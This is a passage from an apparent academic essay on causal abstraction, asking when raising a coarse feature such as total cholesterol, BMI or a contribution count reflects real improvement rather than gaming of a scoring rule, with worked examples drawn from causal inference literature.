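To apply these definitions, one needs both models. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, instead start from the detailed model and the aggregation map and ask whether any correct coarse model exists. They consider aggregation maps that sort the detailed variables into groups and compute one coarse variable from each group. Their abstract invariance condition allows two detailed states to share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. In symbols, for any two detailed states v₁ and v₂ and all background conditions u,

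if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u)),

where f stands for the equations of the detailed model. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model can give the right answer to every question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals if and only if this condition holds, either for the detailed model itself or for another model that answers all such questions identically.

They illustrate the condition with their own version of the cholesterol example, in which HDL and LDL are each 0 or 1. People develop heart disease if LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and otherwise stay healthy, except that a random 10% have the opposite outcome. Total cholesterol is 1 in two states. The probability of heart disease is .9 when LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and .1 when LDL is 0 and HDL is 1. The condition fails for everyone, because people outside the random 10% have heart disease only in the first of these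 states, and people in the 10% have it only in the second.

The difference LDL − HDL passes the test that the sum fails. The difference is 1 when only LDL is high, −1 when only HDL is high, and 0 when both are high or both are low. It merges only the two states with a difference of 0, and in this model both lead to heart disease in the same 10% of people. Xia and Bareinboim warn that this result depends on how simple their model is. It doesn't hold for Spirtes and Scheines's probabilities, where the risk is .4 when both components are low and .3 when both are high.

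Xia and Bareinboim also give an example of a merger that works. A drug comes in two doses and helps only patients who take both and come from a wealthy background, which gives them better nutrition and medical care. The researchers record whether a patient completed the treatment. This puts patients who took no dose, only the first or only the second into one category, which is harmless because a single dose does nothing. Completing the treatment has a definite effect, raising the probability of recovery from .1 to .5.

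A coarse model can still be wrong when the merger is harmless. Wealthy patients are more likely to complete the treatment, so about 85% of those who complete it recover. A coarse model that treated this rate as the effect of the treatment would be wrong, even though a correct one exists.

The condition is hard to check because researchers rarely know the detailed equations. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) write that in many practical settings it is clearly violated or impossible to verify. They extend the theory to such cases using "projected abstractions". One of their examples groups three insurance plans by price. Claims are approved with probability .9 under one cheap plan and .1 under the other, so "switching to a cheap plan" has no single effect.

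### Restricting the available manipulations

A coarse model that fails can become correct if fewer manipulations are available. Suppose Spirtes and Scheines's first version included only the people with low HDL, and nobody could change their HDL. Their total is Low if their LDL is low and Medium if it is high. The risk of heart disease is .4 when the total is Low and .8 when it is Medium, both for people who already have that total and for people who move to it. There is now only one way to reach each total, so the step that failed earlier no longer fails. The coarse model is an exact transformation, and since no two detailed states share a total, it also satisfies the abstract invariance condition.

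It matters that these people have low HDL to begin with. Suppose the population also included people whose total is Medium because they have high HDL and low LDL. Suppose also that the only available manipulations were to do nothing or to set HDL to low and LDL to either value. For someone in this new group, doing nothing leaves the total at Medium, and so does setting HDL to low and LDL to high. The coarse model must predict the same outcome for her in both cases, but for most people like her the outcomes differ.

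If everyone instead has high HDL that they can't change, total cholesterol again has a single effect, but a different one. The total is Medium when LDL is low, with a risk of .1, and High when LDL is high, with a risk of .3. Medium is therefore the safe value in this group, though it is the dangerous value in the other. Each coarse model is correct for the manipulations it covers, but an insurer that applied either model to the wrong group would make serious mistakes.

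*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) makes the restriction an explicit part of the model by requiring the modeller to state how people carry out each coarse manipulation. If researchers change total cholesterol only through a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two components with their total causes less error than if they could use any diet.

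### When an average has a single effect

Restricting manipulations is not the only way to get a valid coarse model. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can have a single effect even when people can change the components in any combination. Their theorem covers n causes, W₁, …, Wₙ, and m effects, Z₁, …, Zₘ, where

Zᵢ = Aᵢ₁W₁ + … + AᵢₙWₙ + noise,

and Aᵢⱼ is the effect of Wⱼ on Zᵢ. Suppose that for each cause Wⱼ, its effects on all the Zs add up to the same number, a. Adding the m equations together then gives

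Z₁ + … + Zₘ = a(W₁ + … + Wₙ) + noise.

Dividing by m gives the relation between the averages:

average of Z = (an/m) × average of W + noise.

(Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, but it should include a factor of n, as in Beckers and Halpern's restatement.) The individual Ws have dropped out, so it doesn't matter which of them changed the average.

Suppose a company records the average contributions and average skill of two engineers, Ana and Ben. Each of Ana's contributions raises her own skill by .4 and Ben's by .1, because he reads her code. Each of Ben's raises his own skill by .3 and Ana's by .2. Every contribution therefore adds .5 to their combined skill, so raising average contributions by one raises average skill by .5, no matter who makes the extra contributions. If Ben learned nothing from contributing and nobody read his code, his contributions would add nothing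 to their combined skill, and the effect of raising average contributions would depend on who made them.

The theorem also requires that the relations be linear, that the causes not affect one another, and that the effects not influence the causes. Each available manipulation must set all the Ws, all the Zs or both, or do nothing. Setting only one W would leave the average uncertain, as with the drug that changed HDL and left LDL alone. But the noise can have any distribution, so the causes may be correlated.

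For a coarse variable to have a single effect on one outcome, every component must have the same effect on that outcome. Total cholesterol is even less likely to meet this condition than the two-component example suggests, because it has a third component, which *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) lists as very low-density lipoprotein (VLDL) cholesterol. All three would have to change the risk of heart disease by the same amount per unit.

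The same algebra works for a weighted sum. Suppose component j has weight αⱼ in the feature and effect βⱼ on the outcome. The feature has a single effect when βⱼ = kαⱼ for every component, with the same k. Each unit of the feature then changes the outcome by k.

### What a verdict requires

None of these authors discusses gaming, so the following condition is an inference from their work. A verdict on a change in a coarse feature is well defined if every available manipulation that produces the change moves the outcome in the same direction. If all raise the outcome, the change is improvement. If none does and the change raises the score, it is gaming. If some raise the outcome and others don't, the change has no verdict until someone specifies how people bring it about.

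This is weaker than the condition in abstraction theory, which requires equal effects. To illustrate the difference, suppose an insurer rewards lower values of either total cholesterol or LDL − HDL, where a low level of LDL or HDL counts as 0 and a high level as 1. The table uses Spirtes and Scheines's first set of probabilities to show the risk of heart disease before and after each change.

| Change in the feature | By lowering LDL | By changing HDL | By changing both | Verdict |
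|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total: High to Medium | .3 → .1 | .3 → .8 | not possible | none |
| Total: Medium to Low | .8 → .4 | .1 → .4 | not possible | none |
| Total: High to Low | not possible | not possible | .3 → .4 | gaming |
| Difference: 1 to 0 | .8 → .4 | .8 → .3 | not possible | improvement |
| Difference: 0 to −1 | .3 → .1 | .4 → .1 | not possible | improvement |
| Difference: 1 to −1 | not possible | not possible | .8 → .1 | improvement |

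The difference fails the abstract invariance condition, because a value of 0 can mean a risk of .3 or .4. But every way of lowering the difference reduces the risk, so the insurer can reward customers for lowering it without asking how they did so. The insurer can't tell exactly how much their health improved, which would matter if it wanted to set the discount in proportion to the benefit.

The second row shows that the starting point also matters. Setting total cholesterol to Low is unambiguous because the risk is always .4. Yet moving from Medium to Low helps people who had high LDL and harms people who had high HDL. A verdict is about a change, so it can be undefined even when the final value has a single effect.

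How much the weaker condition helps depends on what people can do. Suppose a company adds up an applicant's patches and code reviews. Each patch raises her skill by .5, and each review raises it by .3. The total has no single effect on skill because these two effects differ, but an applicant who can only add contributions always improves. If she can also trade patches for reviews, she might do three fewer patches and four more reviews. Her total then rises by one, but her skill falls by .3, since 4 × .3 − 3 × .5 = −.3.

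In a linear model where people can raise and lower every component in any combination, raising the feature guarantees a better outcome only if the components' effects are exactly proportional to their weights, which is also the condition for the feature to have a single effect. The weaker condition, that raising the feature always improves the outcome, is therefore useful mainly when the available manipulations are limited, so it matters whether limiting them is legitimate.

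### Is it legitimate to restrict the manipulations?

Beckers and Halpern think of the available manipulations as the ones we care about, for example because we control them. In one of their examples, a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements to influence 99 voters in three groups of 33. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with each group's total, and it works because nobody can set a single person's vote. A political scientist who wants to know which advertisements to run loses nothing by using it.

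The same reasoning applies to scoring rules. A rule can only cause changes that people can make, so a manipulation that nobody can carry out seems a poor reason to withhold a verdict. Without some restriction on which manipulations count, hardly any coarse feature would pass, since one can nearly always imagine a harmful way to change it.

But restricting the possible actions can also make a poor model look good. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that a causal model has to meet more conditions as the set of possible actions grows. In their cholesterol example, heart disease is a numerical score that on average equals 2 × LDL − HDL. In observational data, the score rises by ½ for each unit of total cholesterol, and a coarse model based on the data treats this as the effect of total cholesterol. A diet that raises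 LDL by one unit contradicts the model, because the score rises by 2 rather than ½.

Jørgensen and colleagues note that the coarse model would be valid for a small enough set of actions. For example, it is valid if the only possible actions are diets that raise LDL and HDL by equal amounts. Raising both by one unit increases the total by 2, so the coarse model predicts a rise of 1 in the score, which matches the true change of 2 − 1 = 1. If no actions are possible, every model that fits the observational data counts as valid. A model can therefore count as valid because it correctly predicts the effects of many manipulations, or only because very few manipulations are possible.

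Someone who believes in the coarse model could also reason in a circle, dismissing the diet that raised LDL by saying it wasn't really an intervention on total cholesterol. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements for matching actions to interventions together allow this defence in every case, so no experiment could refute a model that fits the observational data. To avoid this, the list of available manipulations has to be based on what people can do, not on whether the results agree with the model.

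They consider counting only the simplest action that brings about a change, but the result depends on how one measures simplicity. In their example there are six places to stand, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Places 1, 3 and 5 bring a reward and the others a penalty, so someone who picks a place at random is rewarded two thirds of the time on the left and one third of the time on the right. If the simplest way to go left is to pick any place on the left at random, the coarse model "going left brings a reward two thirds of the time" is correct. If the simplest way is the one that takes the fewest steps, people who go left always end up at place 2 and are penalised, while people who go right always end up at place 5 and are rewarded, which makes the right the better side.

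For scoring rules, effort is the natural measure, since the usual model of behaviour assumes that people choose the easiest way to get a reward. Past data can therefore mislead, because the coarse model may describe how people came to have a feature before anyone rewarded it, while the rule leads them to get it in the easiest way.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia are more sceptical. They think it is hard to find any valid consistency condition, however weak, for the coarse variables that people discuss in real life. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved for very simple coarse variables, which record only whether a quantity is above a threshold. It calls interventions on these variables ill-defined because many different values lie above the threshold. Pass marks and credit cut-offs create variables of this kind.

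Their doubts count less against verdicts than against coarse causal models, because a verdict requires only that the different ways of changing the coarse variable all affect the outcome in the same direction. Someone who moves from below a pass mark to above it may gain a little knowledge or a lot, and either would be improvement. Cases are harder when at least one low-effort manipulation does nothing or does harm. Excluding that manipulation is then acceptable only if it really is unavailable.

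People can become able to change something they couldn't change before, as happened when Freelancer.com launched its writing tool. If an insurer's customers all had low HDL that they couldn't change, the insurer would be right to reward a Low total cholesterol, because they could reach it only by lowering LDL. But if a new drug then made HDL high, a customer with low LDL who took it would cut her risk of heart disease from .4 to .1 and lose her discount, because her total would rise from Low to Medium.

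## What can be said when no single effect exists

An insurer that cannot rule out any of the ways of lowering total cholesterol can still report the range of possible effects of lowering it, or average them. Averaging requires knowing how often people use each way. A modeller can specify these frequencies directly, take them from the current population, or take them from people with similar backgrounds. Each approach can mislead someone who wants to tell improvement from gaming.

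### Reporting the range of effects

To report a range, the insurer needs to know which manipulations are available and what effect each has, but not how often people use them. Consider customers with high HDL and high LDL who move to a Medium total cholesterol level. Their chance of avoiding heart disease rises by .2 if they lower LDL and falls by .5 if they lower HDL, so the range is −.5 to +.2. The insurer could call the change an improvement only if the whole range were above zero, and gaming only if none of it were. Because only part of this range is above zero, the insurer can't reach either verdict.

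The range is easy to calculate for a weighted sum when people can only add to its components. Each unit of component j raises the feature by αⱼ and changes the outcome by βⱼ, so one more unit of the feature changes the outcome by an amount between the smallest and largest of the ratios βⱼ/αⱼ. For the earlier total of patches and code reviews, the range is 0.3 to 0.5. For a total of patches that raise skill by 2 and trivial edits that lower it by 1, the range is −1 to 2. If applicants can also cut back on a component, the range usually has no limits. In the second example, someone who wrote 100 fewer patches and made 101 more trivial edits would raise her count by 1 and lower her skill by 301.

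When the range includes zero, the insurer can still report the mix of manipulations at which the verdict changes. If one manipulation helps by b and the other harms by h, the average effect is zero when a share b/(b + h) of people use the harmful one. For the discount, this share is .2/(.2 + .5) = 2/7, as found earlier, so the insurer has to find out whether the actual share is above or below 2/7.

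A range of average effects can be too narrow. The range of .1 to .8 for the rate of heart disease at a Medium total assumes that people's choices are unrelated to how each choice would affect them. Xia and Bareinboim give the limits without this assumption. The rate can be as low as the share of people who would fall ill whichever way they changed, and as high as the share who would fall ill after at least one of the changes. Suppose the 10% who would fall ill with high HDL and low LDL don't overlap with the 80% who would fall ill with low HDL and high LDL. If everyone chose the way that harmed them, 90% would fall ill, and if everyone avoided it, nobody would. If the 10% all belong to the 80%, the limits are still .1 and .8. Researchers can't observe the overlap directly, because nobody can make the same change in both ways.

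Xia and Bareinboim reject the lowest and highest values as definitions of a coarse effect, because they are extreme and a researcher who asks about the effect is unlikely to mean either. This is a good reason not to report an extreme as *the* effect, but it matters less when the extremes serve as a test, because a verdict that holds even for the worst manipulation doesn't depend on a forecast of what people will do. However, the test gives a harmful manipulation the same weight whether almost nobody or almost everybody would use it, so it often returns no verdict. It also fails without warning if the list of manipulations is incomplete.

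Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define a coarse model's worst-case error as the largest gap between its prediction and the detailed model's result across all available manipulations. If the error is zero, the coarse model is an exact abstraction. Suppose a coarse model predicts a single rate of heart disease at a Medium total, but the true rates are .1 and .8. The best prediction is then .45, which is wrong by .35 either way. The researcher chooses how to measure the gap, and can give no weight to variables she doesn't care about. The paper also defines a version for people who worry only about serious mistakes, which gives the probability that a prediction is off by more than a chosen amount.

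The size of the prediction error doesn't determine whether a change can be judged improvement or gaming. If one manipulation raises the outcome by .3 and another raises it by .5, the best single prediction is .4, which is off by .1 in each case, yet both manipulations are improvement. If one raises the outcome by .01 and the other lowers it by .01, the best single prediction is off by only .01, but the change can't be judged either way.

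### Stating how often people use each manipulation

The worst case may be irrelevant in practice. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room's temperature to 70°F. The room could average 70°F with one corner scorching and the rest freezing, but nobody expects a heater to do that. If the heater has a fan, a fairly even temperature is much more likely. Beckers and colleagues express such knowledge as an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each detailed manipulation given a coarse one.

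*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* includes a similar object in every coarse model, an intervention kernel that gives a probability distribution over the ways of realising each value of the coarse variable. A list of allowed manipulations could exclude impossible ones, such as heating a room by speeding up a single molecule, but it could not record that some of the rest are more common than others.

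Once the modeller has supplied a kernel, the error of the coarse model follows in three steps:

1. Choose a coarse intervention and use the kernel to draw a setting of the components.
2. Run the detailed model with that setting and compute the coarse variables from the result.
3. Compare the distribution of these results with the coarse model's prediction.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin decides whether we see an outcome from the coarse model or the detailed one, the divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives about how the coin landed. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The error is the square root of the largest divergence across the interventions.

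With this measure, the total error from successive simplifications is never more than the sum of their separate errors. The paper shows that a more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lacks this property. In its example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Removing the influence of one from the model produces a divergence of .22, and then removing that of the other produces a divergence of .39. The final model's divergence from the original is 1.52, well above the sum of .61. With both machines at their highest setting, the original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value, and the final model gives .01%. Measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of .2 and .22, and the whole simplification has an error of .37, which is less than their sum. Someone who first merged the sizes of HDL particles into HDL cholesterol,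 and then merged HDL and LDL into total cholesterol, could therefore add the two errors to get an upper limit on the total error.

The error need not be large when a coarse intervention covers detailed ones with very different effects, although it should be according to the paper. The kernel averages the detailed results before they are compared with the coarse model's prediction. In Spirtes and Scheines's population, about 73% of people with a Medium total have high LDL. If the kernel uses that mix and the coarse model predicts the recorded rate of .61, the prediction matches the average and the error is zero, even though one manipulation leads to a rate of .1 and the other to .8.

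Beckers and colleagues average in a different order. They first measure the gap between the coarse prediction and the result of each detailed manipulation, and then average these gaps using the intervention distribution. For the same model and mix, the gaps are about .19 and .51, and their weighted average is about .28. An error of zero on this measure means that every manipulation with a positive probability agrees with the coarse model, whereas on the other measure it may only mean that the differences cancel. Someone judging gaming should therefore prefer the average of the gaps.

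With any measure, whoever supplies the kernel can decide the verdict. An insurer that wants to keep its discount can assume that few customers lower HDL, and a critic can assume that more do. Stating the assumption is still better than hiding it, because others can then ask for evidence.

### A test of the measures on simulated systems

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty measures of whether a coarse explanation is valid. It uses ten simulated systems for which the correct coarse explanation is known. One is a gas, simulated particle by particle and described by the gas laws. Another is an early microprocessor, simulated transistor by transistor and described by its logic gates or its instructions. Each system also has incorrect explanations, made for example by altering the coarse model or the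 aggregation map. A good measure should give a correct explanation an error of at most .10 and an incorrect one an error of at least .15.

Comparing only the outputs of the two models did not reliably distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones. Neither did measuring how outputs respond to inputs or how much information the models share. Measures based on interventions did best, provided they also disturbed the variables the explanation leaves out. If disturbing those variables changes the result, the explanation has omitted something that matters.

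Méloux and colleagues include this check in their own measure, the causal abstraction error. It averages the size of the gaps between the coarse and detailed results over randomly sampled interventions, so opposite errors don't cancel. They tested it in six further experiments, each with a fault that is hard to see without the right intervention. The measure detected all six faults, but missed two without the check on omitted variables. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure developed for neural networks, detected only two.

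In the earlier car insurance example, a coarse model of motorcycle licences and accidents would fail this check, because accidents also change when defensive driving does. But an insurer can't disturb its customers' driving as freely as a programmer can disturb a simulation, so it would need other evidence.

For most of the systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect an incorrect explanation. But the number needed is inversely proportional to how often the explanation fails. If a harmful manipulation makes up 1% of the sample, it takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A manipulation that is rare in a random sample may also be the one most people choose under a scoring rule, because it takes them the least effort. A test of the rule should therefore sample each manipulation as often as people would use it.

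The test has limits as evidence. Méloux and colleagues chose the systems and faults, based the thresholds on their own results and proposed the measure that performed best. All the coarse models were deterministic. Every system also had a correct coarse explanation, so the test shows which measures can identify one, but not what to do about a feature that has none, such as total cholesterol.

### Using the mix found in the population

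Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, doubt that practitioners will agree on a kernel when a coarse variable has many components. As a default, they suggest assuming that when someone sets the coarse variable to a value, its components take the mix already found among cases with that value. They call this a natural intervention.

Their main example is two identical shops. Each sells two products, and the owners want to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. Let the prices be α₁ and α₂, and let the sales of the two products vary independently, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The owner of shop A changes the total by reproducing the mix of products that usually goes with the new total. She finds that each extra item adds

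(α₁σ₁² + α₂σ₂²)/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

to revenue. This is also the slope of the line that best fits the shop's past sales. The owner of shop B leaves product 1 alone and advertises product 2 more or less heavily until the total is right. She finds that each extra item adds α₂.

For example, suppose the prices are 10 and 2, the variances are 3 and 1, and the two products sell equally well on average. The table adds two other ways of changing the total that Zhu and colleagues mention.

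| How the owner changes total sales | Revenue per extra item |
|---|---|
| Keep the mix that usually goes with each total (shop A) | 8 |
| Advertise only the cheap product (shop B) | 2 |
| Expand to a country with similar customers, so that all sales grow by the same percentage | about 6 |
| Sell only the expensive product | 10 |

The slope in the past data is 8 in every case. Sales of the expensive product vary more, so a high total usually means the shop has sold many expensive items. Shop B's advertising produces a high total without many expensive sales.

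Zhu and colleagues call the relation between total sales and revenue confounded if revenue at an observed total differs from revenue when someone sets that total. By this definition the relation is unconfounded in shop A and confounded in shop B, although the shops have the same prices, customers and past data. Confounding usually means that two variables share a hidden cause, but nothing outside the shop affects both total sales and revenue here. The past slope misleads shop B's owner only because of how she changes the total.

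Confounding can also disappear. Suppose customers who buy an item on promotion always buy another at full price. Promotions then affect both the number of full-price sales and total revenue, which is confounding in the usual sense. Zhu and colleagues prove that if full prices differ enough between products, the owner can choose a mix of products for which setting the number of full-price sales gives exactly the revenue that past data suggest. She can't do this if all the full prices are the same.

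When someone judging gaming finds that raising a feature improved the outcome less than past data suggested, a hidden common cause may be responsible, but people may also have changed a different component from the one that used to vary. Conversely, an experiment that agrees with past data doesn't prove that there was no common cause.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the components and the outcome have no common cause, the effect of a natural intervention equals the relation already present in the coarse data, so we can calculate it without knowing how the components work. In Spirtes and Scheines's population, this gives a rate of heart disease of .4 for a Low total, .61 for Medium and .3 for High. These are the recorded rates that would lead the insurer described earlier to cancel its discount.

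That decision would be correct for a manipulation that reproduces the population's mix, in which most people reach Medium with high LDL and low HDL. It depends on the population as well as on biology. Suppose that in another country high HDL has a probability of .4 and high LDL a probability of .2, the reverse of the original figures, while each combination carries the same risk as before. Most people with a Medium total there have high HDL, and their rate of heart disease is

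(.32 × .1 + .12 × .8)/.44 = .29.

Moving from High to Medium now lowers the risk from .3 to .29, so the same discount would count as an incentive to improve. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a natural intervention means something different in each population.

The natural intervention is also unlike anything a discount makes people do. When it sets everyone's total to Medium, it assigns new components even to people whose total is already Medium, so some of them would exchange low LDL for high LDL. Real customers whose total already qualifies would do nothing. An insurer also can't choose which kind of cholesterol its customers lower, whereas a shop owner can at least choose which products to promote, though Zhu and colleagues note that reproducing a mix of thousands of products could be costly.

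### Projected abstractions

The mix may also differ between groups within the population. If a coarse variable has a recorded cause, one could use the mix among everyone with a given value of the variable, or only among those who also share the cause. Zhu and colleagues prove that the two choices predict the same outcome only if the cause gives no further information about the outcome once the coarse variable is known.

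Xia and Bareinboim's projected abstractions use the mix among people who share the cause. In their example of insurance plans grouped by price, mentioned earlier, two equally common companies sell the cheap plans in different proportions. A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive and wants to know how a cheap plan affects the chance that the insurer approves a claim.

| Plan | Share of plans at company 1 | Share of plans at company 2 | Chance of approval |
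|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap plan A | .4 | .1 | .9 |
| Cheap plan B | .1 | .4 | .1 |
| Expensive plan | .5 | .5 | .9 |

At company 1, plan A makes up .4 of the .5 that are cheap, or 80%. The chance of approval under "a cheap plan" there is

.8 × .9 + .2 × .1 = .74.

At company 2 the shares are reversed, and the chance is .2 × .9 + .8 × .1 = .26. The average over both companies is .50. (Xia and Bareinboim print .596, because they weight the companies by .7 and .3, but their model makes them equally common.)

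The construction splits the plan into a recorded part, whether it is cheap, and an unrecorded part, whether a cheap plan is A or B. It treats the unrecorded part as noise, with the probabilities found at each company. Setting the plan to "cheap" fixes the recorded part and leaves whether the plan is A or B to chance. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way gives correct results for every question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, provided that coarse interventions have this meaning.

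Because the noise depends on the company, the causal graph has to change. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so it makes no difference once the plan is known. In the coarse model, the company still makes a difference (.74 versus .26), so the graph needs an arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give general rules for adding such links. Under one rule, two effects of an ambiguous variable may share a hidden cause. In the cholesterol example, a graph showing only total cholesterol, Disease 1 and Disease 2 would have to link the two diseases directly, because they are related among people with a Medium total.

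A researcher can use the method on real data without knowing the detailed equations, but she does need to know the amended graph, including which coarse variables are ambiguous. She can then apply the ordinary methods for estimating effects from coarse data. In the insurance example, she would compare approval rates for cheap and expensive plans within each company and then average the results across companies.

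Xia and Bareinboim tested the amended graph on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit affects the image, the image affects a label for its colour, and the coarse variable records only whether the image is light or dark. They trained three neural networks to estimate how setting the image affects the label for a given digit. One used the full images, and the other two used the coarse variable, one with the original graph and one with the amended graph. With more data, the error fell for the network using the full images and for the one using the amended graph, which was the more accurate of the two. The network using the original graph never learned the right answer.

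In another experiment, the networks had to generate images of a digit after an intervention. Digits and colours were correlated in the training data, so that zeros were usually red and fives cyan, but setting the digit to zero should produce zeros of every colour. An earlier method by Xia and Bareinboim could do this when it compressed each image to sixteen numbers, but not to a single yes-or-no value. The new method could do it even with the single value, because it drew the missing details from their distribution in the data. Both experiments measure how well a network reproduces the process that generated the data, and neither includes anything that responds to an incentive.

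The figure of .74 can mislead even when nobody responds to an incentive, because each customer's chance of approval is either 90% or 10%, depending on the plan. Suppose a regulator rewards people for switching from an expensive plan to a cheap one. The coarse model would show the chance of approval falling from .9 to .74 at company 1. But customers who switch to plan A would still have a 90% chance, while those who switch to plan B would drop to 10%.

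Xia and Bareinboim also consider defining "a cheap plan" by each person's own history, so that it means plan A for someone who would have had plan A anyway. This seems closer to how people behave, since those who already qualify for a reward have no reason to change. But it can create confounding where the detailed model has none, because whatever determined the person's original plan then affects approval by a second route. It also doesn't settle what "a cheap plan" means for people who would have had the expensive one, and these are the people a reward for cheap plans is meant to influence.

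### A mix that the rule itself changes

Natural interventions and projected abstractions both take their mix from past data. A kernel doesn't have to, but a modeller without a forecast of people's behaviour will probably use past data too. All three can then fail in the same way, because announcing a rule may change the mix.

Zhu and colleagues point out that one can reproduce the past slope by dividing each extra unit of the total among the components in proportion to their variances. People who respond to a rule that counts every component equally, and whose costs are quadratic, divide it in proportion to 1/cⱼ, where cⱼ is the cost of changing component j. If the components have different effects, the past slope is reliable only when the two divisions agree. That requires the components' past variances to be proportional to 1/cⱼ, so the components that varied most must have the lowest costs.

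Open-source contributions could easily violate this condition. Suppose again that each patch raises skill by 2 and each trivial edit lowers it by 1. Before the rule, few people bother with trivial edits, so the variance is 9 for patches and 1 for edits. If the two vary independently, each extra contribution in the company's records goes with

(9 × 2 − 1 × 1)/10 = 1.7

more points of skill. The company then starts to score applicants on their contributions. If patches cost four times as much as edits, only a fifth of the new contributions are patches, as in the earlier table, and each new contribution changes skill by .2 × 2 − .8 × 1 = −.4. The natural intervention predicted improvement, and the rule produces gaming.

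Taking account of recorded causes doesn't prevent this, because past data contain no cases in which the new rule was one of the causes. If company 1 received a subsidy for every customer on a cheap plan, and plan B was cheaper to provide, it might stop selling plan A. The chance of approval on its cheap plans would then fall from .74 to .1. The range of .1 to .9 would still be correct, unless the company also introduced a new cheap plan with a chance of approval below .1.

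## What trials and observational data measure when the feature is coarse

A designer who distrusts the mix in past data can look for a study of the feature's effect or run one herself. She will get a single number, such as the change in skill per extra contribution. If contributions come in several kinds, that number is an average over the kinds that people in the study happened to make, so another equally good study of the same feature can produce a different number.

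### Consistency and versions of a treatment

Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome a person would have if someone set their treatment, A, to the value a. Studies record only what actually happened, so researchers need an assumption that links the two. They call it consistency:

if A = a, then Y = Y(a).

*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that such estimation requires a treatment to have one well-defined meaning. The choice of clinician or equipment must make no difference. Otherwise researchers are "comparing different treatments under the same label".

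In 2009 VanderWeele split the consistency assumption into two parts. Let Y(a, k) be a person's outcome under version k of treatment a. The first part, treatment variation irrelevance, holds if Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every pair of versions k and k′. The second part is that a person who received version k of treatment a has the outcome Y(a, k), which is hard to doubt. So when consistency fails, it is usually because different versions lead to different outcomes.

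Random assignment, as in the two trials of lowering total cholesterol, doesn't solve this problem. It secures only exchangeability, the assumption that treated and untreated people are comparable. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* lists consistency as a separate assumption.

*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for at least three months, and others stop sooner. Some also use formula, and some feed breast milk from a bottle. A mother who starts because a health programme asked her to may then feed her infant differently than a mother who chose to start, so her infant's weight at three months may differ too.

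Suppose that continuing for three months adds 200 grams to an infant's weight and stopping early adds 50 (the numbers are invented). If 80% of the mothers who choose to start also continue, a study of them finds an average effect of .8 × 200 + .2 × 50 = 170 grams. If only 40% of the mothers in the programme continue, the programme adds .4 × 200 + .6 × 50 = 110 grams.

Hernán and VanderWeele (2011) interpret a number like 170 for such "compound treatments" as the effect of giving each mother a version drawn at random from the mix in the study. An observational study can estimate even this only if the researchers adjust for whatever influences both the version people get and their outcome. The estimate carries over to another population only if the mix is the same there. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives a general condition for carrying results over, that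 people with the same treatment and the same recorded characteristics have the same outcomes in both populations. The condition fails for the mothers in the programme, because "started breastfeeding" covers different behaviour in the two groups.

A scoring rule makes such a violation likely, because announcing it can change the mix.

### The dispute over obesity

The best-known argument about versions concerns body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A man who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 98 kilograms has a BMI of 32, above the usual threshold of 30 for obesity. He has to lose a little over 6 kilograms to get below 30, and he could do that by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking.

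Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that "the effect of obesity on mortality" is ill defined because different ways of lowering BMI affect mortality differently. They said researchers should instead name an intervention, such as an hour of exercise a day, and estimate its effect. According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins saw a similar shortcoming in their influential paper on confounding, which had not stressed that an exposure should be something one can change. The statistician Paul Holland had already summarized the principle as "no causation without manipulation".

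Judea Pearl, who developed the do-notation, replied in 2018 that the effect of obesity is a property of the causal model and doesn't depend on how, or whether, anyone could change BMI. If the model contains an equation for mortality that includes BMI, one can replace the equation for BMI with BMI := 28 and compute the result. The effects of actual exercise or smoking are a separate matter, since both also affect mortality in ways that don't involve BMI.

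An invented example shows how the positions differ. Suppose that getting his BMI below 30 lowers the man's risk of dying in the next ten years by 1 percentage point. Apart from its effect on BMI, the exercise he would need lowers the risk by another point, while smoking raises it by 5 points. Losing weight by exercise then lowers his risk by 2 points, and losing it by smoking raises his risk by 4. Hernán and Taubman would report these as the effects of two different interventions. Pearl would add that the lower BMI contributed the same 1-point reduction in both cases.

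Suppose an insurer wants to give a discount for a BMI below 30. On Hernán and Taubman's view, it can't ask whether a lower BMI is an improvement. It can ask whether offering the discount improves health, because offering a discount is something an insurer can do, and it can test this by making the offer to only some customers. It might instead decide to reward exercise.

On Pearl's view a lower BMI is an improvement worth 1 point, and the insurer can predict the effect of an untried discount by adding the side effects of how it expects customers to respond. This is useful because nobody can run a trial of every possible rule, but the insurer needs the right model and has to know how customers will respond before it can judge the discount. A customer who smokes to get his BMI below 30 has improved one cause of his health and damaged another. He is gaming, because his score improves without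 his health improving.

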